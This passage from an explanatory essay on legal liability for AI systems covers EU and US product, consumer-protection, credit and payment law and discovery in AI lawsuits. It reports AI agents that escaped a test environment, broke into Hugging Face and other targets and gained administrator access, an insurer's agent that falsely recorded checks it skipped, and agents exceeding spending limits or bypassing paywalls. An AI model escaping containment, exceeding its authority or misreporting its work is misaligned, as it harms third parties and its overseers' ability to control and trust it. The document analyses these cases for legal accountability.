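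The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. American law has no equivalent general rule to help a claimant who cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

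A breach of mandatory safety requirements that protect against the harm in question also creates a presumption of defect. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, an injured person cannot yet rely on a breach of them to raise this presumption.

It is unclear how far the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because its recitals treat software as a product but not information. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the affected area for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot to the newspaper, but the claimant would reply that the chatbot's function is to produce answers, so dangerous answers are a defect in the software.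 The claimant's argument seems stronger, because a newspaper does not generate new advice for each reader, but a court will have to decide.

Companies cannot use contract terms to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. If the hardware shop were in Lyon, the developer's liability cap would not affect the customer's claim. She could sue the developer as the manufacturer, but could sue the shop only if it had sold the chatbot under its own name, substantially modified it, or otherwise counted as part of the supply chain. A claim against the shop for putting an untested chatbot on its website would depend on French law.

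The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, except where the property or data is used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

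The withdrawal matters less to a rejected job applicant than to somebody who loses savings after careless advice from an AI agent. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof in the applicant's favour once facts suggest discrimination, whereas the person who lost savings has to prove fault and causation under national law.

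## Consumer protection law and state attorneys general

Under consumer protection law, a government lawyer can sue over a misleading claim without an injured client, and often without showing that anyone lost money. These statutes are therefore useful when an AI system's failure has no obvious victim, although they work better against companies' statements than against the behavior of their systems.

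### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC has no authority over banks, whose own regulators handle similar conduct.

Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

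1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to find anyone who believed the claim, or prove that the company knew it was false.

Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

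The health insurer's agent discussed earlier falsely records having checked every medical file. If its decisions are correct, an unfairness claim would probably fail, as a negligence claim would, because there is no substantial injury. But if the vendor told insurers that the agent checks every file, that statement became false when the agent first skipped one, and it would matter to an insurer choosing between products. The vendor may therefore have deceived its customers even if the agent made the correct decision for every patient.

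The main weakness of deception law as an alignment incentive is that the same vendor could have avoided the problem by promising nothing. A developer can also make a deception case harder to win by replacing "checks every file" with "helps you work smarter", which is too vague to be false. The government proves deception by comparing a sentence on a website with the company's test results. If it instead claims that the agent's behaviour was unfair, it has to prove an injury and weigh it against the product's benefits, which for a general-purpose model could include almost anything.

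Some laws limit companies' ability to avoid deception claims by saying nothing, because they require specific disclosures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it prohibits materially false statements about those risks.

### How state statutes differ

Every state has its own statute against deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. These are the rules in four large states:

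| State | What the attorney general can challenge | Maximum civil penalty | What a private claimant can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | An injunction and restitution, but only after losing money or property |
| Florida | Unfair or deceptive practices | $10,000 per wilful violation, more for some victims | Actual damages |
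| New York | Deceptive practices and, since February 2026, unfair or abusive ones | $5,000 per violation | Damages for deception only |
| Texas | False, misleading or deceptive practices | $10,000 per violation, more for some victims | Economic losses, up to three times as much if the company acted knowingly |

California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state can treat a business's breach of nearly any other law as unfair competition. A lender that breaks a federal credit rule, for instance, may also owe California a penalty.

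Consumer protection penalties are small per violation but can add up to large totals. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A chatbot developer can show one misleading claim to millions of people on a single web page, so its violations could also be numerous.

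The FTC has less financial power over a first offence. It generally cannot collect civil penalties for a breach of Section 5 alone. It can collect them for a breach of an existing order or of certain rules, up to a maximum of about $53,000 per violation in 2025. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not recover customers' money through the court procedure it usually used. The FTC can still get refunds in some cases through a slower procedure or a settlement.

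### The FTC's cases and its retreat

Most of the FTC's recent AI cases have been about advertising. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. In April the FTC finalised an order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people. In August it sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, over what the company had told them about earnings and refunds.

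The FTC's case against Workado shows how the deception test works. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that on general text the tool was right only 53% of the time. The 2025 order prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence, but the company could keep selling the detector without improving it if it described it honestly.

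Unfairness claims can cover how a company uses AI, regardless of what its advertising says. Much of the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned such use. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, without taking reasonable steps to test its accuracy or prevent harm. Staff followed some customers around the shops or told them to leave. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

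The FTC has since become less willing to act against an AI tool for what people might do with it. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of helping users deceive the public, because the service could turn a few words into a detailed product review containing facts the user never supplied. The resulting order prohibited Rytr from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, following a White House plan to have it review past orders for burdens on AI innovation. The agency concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation.

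The reversal is defensible on the facts, because the FTC had relied largely on what the tool made possible and had little evidence that buyers had read false reviews. But developers can reasonably infer that the FTC's current leadership will not bring a case over a dangerous capability without a false claim or a proven injury.

In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used a power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

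### State actions against developers and lenders

Texas brought an early case about an AI system's error rate against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative tool that summarised patients' records. Pieces advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, a figure the Texas attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Under a settlement in September 2024, Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures. That explanation could be one of the few available to a hospital choosing software that may fall outside the FDA's device rules.

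Massachusetts went further in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. One of its models used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest did not admit liability, but it agreed to test its models and keep written controls over them. This remedy is unusually close to what model risk management would have required, although Earnest is not a bank.

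Since then, states have sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over harm to children. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as deceptive trade practices. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction, and the surrender of profits.

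Florida is suing OpenAI over both its statements and its product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and answering "Not so." The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and that OpenAI falsely assured users it was safe. If the court finds that a chatbot is not a product, the strict liability claim may fail, but the claim about false assurances should survive.

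By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, and encourages paranoia. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

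In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets but, according to Hugging Face, no other customer-facing material. OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

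Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI in early August and told it to keep all its records of the Hugging Face incident. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) quotes their view that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. That word could mislead readers, because the agents were supposed to be confined to a test.

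California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays the BBC's report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the break-in.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officers act against a public nuisance. It makes these main allegations:

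- OpenAI knew that its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, but removed safeguards from them during training and testing.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions, while failing to follow its own policies.
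- Its agents attacked other targets, including a foreign government's health databases, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public, according to Xinhua. The gap is the most damaging figure in the case, but the public disclosure was deceptive only if OpenAI gave the impression that 27 was the full count. The two numbers may also use different definitions of losing control.

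Bonta wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of one million Californians reached by a false assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to emphasise what OpenAI said.

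OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The company says it will keep working with the attorney general.

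There is evidence that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in the same month. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites press reports that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and that another bypassed a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. But a company cannot defend a false statement about its own monitoring by showing that its competitors had similar accidents. That argument is stronger against the nuisance claim, where the court may ask what a responsible developer could have done.

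In response to Bonta's claims, OpenAI might argue that some of its statements about safety contributed to a public debate, and that the First Amendment protects them more strongly than commercial speech such as advertising. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its factories could be commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential customers. OpenAI also relies partly on customers' trust to sell its models, so the comparison favours the state.

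A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. California has used this theory against companies before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was hazardous. The case settled for $305 million. That hazard was already in a great many houses, whereas the Hugging Face attack directly harmed one platform and some of its customers, so Bonta has to show that the continuing tests threaten many more people. Courts elsewhere have been wary of stretching nuisance law this far. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

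### Liability for agents that act against their developer's wishes

California's suit is the closest test so far of liability for a system that acts against its developer's intent, because no user asked for the attack at Hugging Face and OpenAI did not want it. In the private injury suits over ChatGPT, by contrast, the chatbot was conversing with users, as OpenAI had released it to do. Workday's software likewise ranked applicants because employers wanted it to.

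The court may be able to decide the case without saying much about the agents. Bonta mostly blames OpenAI for its own decisions, such as testing dangerous models without enough oversight and telling the public that its oversight was adequate. On this view, the agents' behaviour was a foreseeable hazard, like a fire in a badly run laboratory, and it doesn't matter that nobody at OpenAI intended it.

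Another suit raises the question of intent more directly. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also relies on California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

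LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission". The ban on the autonomy defence may not help LASST prove "knowingly". If OpenAI did learn of the attack only days later, it can argue that it did not knowingly access anything, which is different from arguing that the AI did it. LASST could reply that OpenAI knew what its agents tended to do. That would stretch the meaning of "knowingly" a long way, and I think a court could rule either way.

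Since voters amended California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, private groups suing under it must also show that they lost money or property. The four nonprofits suing five AI companies probably cannot claim to have been hacked. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. Attorney General Bonta does not need to show such a loss.

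The nonprofits quote the developers' own warnings about catastrophic risk. These warnings help a developer defend against a deception claim, since it can say that it hid nothing, but they weaken its defense against a nuisance or negligence claim because they show that it knew of the danger and carried on.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Older federal rules, including those on credit refusals, apply to a bank's AI even though the banking agencies excluded generative and agentic systems from their model risk guidance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Failing to reach the lender's minimum score is not a specific enough reason.

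The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. One method it suggests for finding them is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum. In the regression from the banking example, debt at 40% of income adds 0.8 to the score and one missed payment adds 0.7. If people who narrowly qualify have debts of 25% of income and no missed payments, the applicant is worse by 0.3 on debt and by 0.7 on missed payments, so the bank should list the missed payment first.

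A language model that decides applications by itself does not produce such a calculation, and the reasons it generates may not be the real ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving reasons. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so it does not depend on the circulars. A cautious bank would let the agent gather documents and leave the decision to a model the bank can explain.

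The notice can also expose an agent's mistakes. Suppose the loan agent reads an applicant's income of $50,000 as $5,000. The applicant's $20,000 of debt then appears to be 400% of yearly income, and the estimated probability of default rises to about 99%. The bank's notice will say the applicant's debts are too high relative to income, and the applicant may realise something is wrong. If the agent instead overstates an applicant's income, the applicant gets the loan and no notice, so the error stays hidden.

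In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July, to remove disparate impact as a basis for liability under the regulation. The amendment kept the duty to give reasons. In a case like the one against Earnest, the claim about unequal effects would now have to rely mainly on state law, while the claim about inaccurate reasons would still have a federal basis.

### When an agent makes an unwanted payment

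The other set of rules, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, covers electronic payments from bank accounts and limits what a customer loses when somebody makes an unauthorised payment. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, a customer who reports the theft within two business days of learning of it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

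A payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if a customer gives a card to another person who then spends more than agreed, the customer bears the whole loss, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person's payments were no longer authorised.

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that this exception could make customers pay for their agents' mistakes. One task it gives as an example is to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. Suppose a customer, Ana, gives that instruction and her debit card details to an outside company's shopping agent, which buys a $1,900 laptop from a seller that refuses returns. If a thief had bought it, Ana would lose $50 and her bank $1,850. Since her own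 agent bought it, she probably loses $1,900, less whatever the laptop is worth to her.

Ana could argue that the exception does not apply because software is not a "person". That probably would not help. If the agent is merely her tool, she made the payment herself, and if the company behind it is the person she gave her card to, the exception covers it. The result changes with the facts:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
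|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the $500 limit | Ana | She supplied the card details |
| The agent bought again after Ana told the bank to stop accepting its payments | The bank | Her notice ended the exception |
| A criminal hijacked the agent and used her card | The bank, apart from Ana's share of up to $50 if she reports it quickly | The criminal had no authority, though the bank may dispute this |
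| The bank's own agent paid a bill twice | The bank | It has to correct its own errors |
| The agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet | Ana | Regulation E may not apply |

Card networks offer more protection than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that they have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments and given cardholders additional rights to reverse a charge. But a promise about unauthorised payments may not help Ana, for the same reason that Regulation E doesn't.

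The association also fears that agents looking for low fees will move payments to new networks, including ones that use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Those networks may offer fewer protections. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting the 1978 act to cover some of these payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

The banks suggest private network rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks, rather than immediate legislation. The suggestion is sensible, though it also serves the banks' interests, because angry customers will go to their bank first. The company that runs Ana's agent could enforce her $500 limit with ordinary software that blocks any larger payment, whatever the language model outputs. Regulation E gives the company little reason to do so, since the loss falls on Ana or her bank unless a contract or another law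 shifts it.

Senator Mark Warner has argued that agents in financial services should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as other fiduciaries do. His draft AI Agent Act is more modest. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter in Support of AI Agent Act* (2026) describes a bill that would have the FTC convene several agencies to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and error by agents acting for users, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop technical standards for such agents. Warner had not formally introduced the bill as of the letter's date, 27 August, and the provisions the letter describes do not specify who would bear the losses when an agent makes a mistake.

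## Discovery: what lawsuits force companies to disclose

California complains that OpenAI revealed little in response to the state's subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack. The state has since sued, so it can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose more. Private claimants can do the same if their cases reach discovery. Discovery can uncover test results that regulators never see, but most of what companies hand over goes only to the opposing lawyers.

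### From a company's files to the public record

A defendant in a US federal court usually responds to the complaint with a motion to dismiss. The judge then decides whether the alleged facts, if true, make a plausible claim. The Supreme Court made this test stricter in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009). *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) argues that the cost of discovery has become a justification for restrictive procedures like this one. The test is hard for people suing over AI to meet because, like the rejected job applicants, they may need the company's records to describe what went wrong.

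A company must preserve relevant evidence, and stop any routine deletion of it, as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses irreplaceable electronic records, a judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent.

Each side can request documents, send written questions and take depositions, which are interviews under oath. Each side can also require a company to choose a witness to testify on its behalf about listed topics, which helps when no single engineer knows how a whole system works.

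A discovery request must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money involved, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A dispute over an airline refund would hardly justify making a company disclose its model's training data, but a wrongful death claim might well justify making it hand over the model's safety tests.

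Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an engineer runs a routine test on a chatbot, emailing the results to a company lawyer does not make them privileged. If outside lawyers commission the test to prepare for a lawsuit, the company can probably withhold the results.

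Judges routinely approve protective orders, under which the other side may use confidential documents only for that case. The public sees a document if a party attaches it to a court filing and the judge does not seal it, or if a lawyer shows it at trial. A case can end before then in several ways:

- The judge dismisses it, as OpenAI has asked in the Tumbler Ridge litigation.
- A contract sends it to arbitration, where hearings are private and the arbitrator usually allows less discovery.
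- The parties settle. Their agreement may require the claimant to return or destroy the documents.
- The defendant files for bankruptcy, which automatically pauses most lawsuits against it.

Even a case that continues can leave the public with heavily redacted filings.

### ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The publishers wanted to know how much of their work OpenAI had trained on and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The court ordered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

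The larger dispute was over users' conversations. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Later that year she ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of these had nothing to do with their claims that ChatGPT's output infringes their work, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

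OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this proposal in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even unrelated logs could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, and that Wang had relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

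Researchers could use a random sample of that size to study many questions unrelated to copyright. If ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate fairly well. But the protective order restricts how the publishers can use the logs, so their experts cannot simply pass them to medical researchers.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing logs from before and after the filter would be a good test of whether it works. She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal.

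Four months later, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for misleading it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say the company had been searching its training data and logs for their articles since before the first of them sued, and that its corporate witness admitted this in a second deposition in April. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete logs after the preservation order. Among other sanctions, they want the judge to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

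This is one side's brief, and the public copy omits the witness's key answers. In it, the publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over these disputes, far more than one injured user could pay for. The parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

After almost three years, outsiders still do not know how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. If the judge grants the sanctions, outsiders may never learn this from the case, because the court would assume an answer instead of measuring the frequency.

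### The privacy cost

OpenAI had to keep the conversations of people who were not parties to the case. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce had good reason to think it would disappear. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

The 20 million logs exclude deleted chats, temporary chats and business accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, which makes them less intrusive than that order might suggest. It is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details. Even with names removed, a user who mentions a rare disease, a small town and a job at its only school could be easy to identify.

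OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself would have exposed fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust the company's search. They now accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting what it could search. A neutral expert could run the search instead, at some expense. A developer could also protect users by storing less data, but it would then have less evidence to produce if a user is harmed.

### Care-denial software in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

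The orders in *Lokken* are closer to what a regulator might demand. Patients and patients' estates allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth denied payment for care after a hospital stay by using nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need such care. The algorithm is not generative, but a court could order much the same disclosure about an AI agent that handled claims.

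Federal law displaced several claims, but the contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the nH Predict tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the request in the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). An Optum spokesperson says the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

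The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, draws the line between what UnitedHealth must disclose and what it may keep:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may keep |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who they were | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines it is based on |
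| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend how much care patients get | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

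The claimants can use these documents to show why the company adopted the tool and what it told its staff. They will have more difficulty measuring the tool's accuracy, since their experts cannot rerun it on old cases without its data and rules. Elkins had reason to refuse the data and rules, because the contract claims concern who made the decisions, not how accurate the predictions were. A regulator checking the tool's safety would probably have started with its accuracy.

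Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth had until that date to produce tens of thousands of documents. Those documents went to the claimants' lawyers. The most striking figure in the March order is already public. It came from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline.

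### Safety records from chatbot makers

Suits against chatbot makers have so far given the public more allegations than internal documents. *Garcia* settled before trial, and the claim that OpenAI overrode its safety team before the Tumbler Ridge shooting is still only an allegation.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that New Mexico's attorney general, in a court filing in the state's case against Meta, had quoted internal company messages obtained through discovery. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected staff proposals for stronger limits on chatbots' romantic and sexual conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

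Discovery also requires claimants to disclose information. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with any eulogies and photographs. Requests like these may persuade some families to settle or not to sue.

Much more became public in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the exhibits, which include a 2015 email from Sam Altman proposing an AI lab that would make safety a priority.

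Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. A former employee had told the New York Times about this in 2024, so the trial mostly confirmed it under oath. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, said the company's internal governance failures were a reason to embrace stronger regulation (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*).

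The judge limited such evidence. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with Altman. Outsiders learned a good deal about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions, but much less about how its models behaved in tests. They learned that much partly because Musk could afford a trial and had little interest in a quiet settlement, which a bereaved family usually has good reasons to accept.

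### Discovery as a substitute for regulatory reporting

Zambrano defends discovery as a form of regulation. The United States relies on private lawsuits to enforce many of its most important statutes, and discovery gives private parties something like the subpoena power of a federal agency. On this view, companies behave better because they know outsiders may read their files. If that is right, a developer has a reason to test its models even when no regulator asks it to, since having no test records would look bad in court.

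Discovery has exposed dangers that regulators missed. Impact Fund's *How Litigation Advances Our Democracy* describes examples from the law professor Alexandra Lahav, including defective airbags and juice contaminated with bacteria.

Lawsuits can also give a company information about its own operations, according to *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015). A complaint may describe an incident that staff never reported to managers, and discovery may turn up details that an internal investigation missed. The lawyers assemble the evidence into an argument that managers can learn from. Schwartz found that most hospitals make some effort to learn from lawsuits, but few police departments do. She suggests that most police departments lack the incentives and staff to do so, and do not see lawsuits as a useful source of information.

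An AI developer may have less to learn from a lawsuit about what its product said, because it usually has the logs. But the logs don't record what happens after the user closes the window, so the developer may learn only from a legal complaint that one conversation among billions ended in a death.

Discovery is still a poor replacement for routine reporting. Schwartz points out that very few people who are harmed sue, and that damages depend on how badly the claimant was hurt, not on how badly the defendant behaved. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people and 20 sue. If half of their complaints survive a motion to dismiss and nine of the remaining ten claimants settle, one case reaches trial. A medical device maker, by contrast, must report serious injuries to the FDA whether or not anybody sues.

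### How testing creates evidence against the company

A company that looks for dangers also creates a record that it knew about them, which can be used against it in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59, and the victims' lawyers had a General Motors memo estimating that preventing fatal fuel fires was worth $2.40 per existing car.

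Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, agrees that the memo was wrong, because GM had put far too low a value on each life. At the value economists were using at the time of the trial, about $7 million per life, moving the tank would have had a benefit of $77 per car, and GM should have moved it. But he argues that juries punished carmakers for doing the analysis at all, and that GM later stopped doing it. GM's investigation of the ignition-switch defect behind its 2014 recall mentions no safety studies of the switch. GM had told officials to avoid words such as "defect".

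Viscusi tested the idea on nearly 700 people eligible for jury service, in two studies. Each participant read one version of a case in which a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

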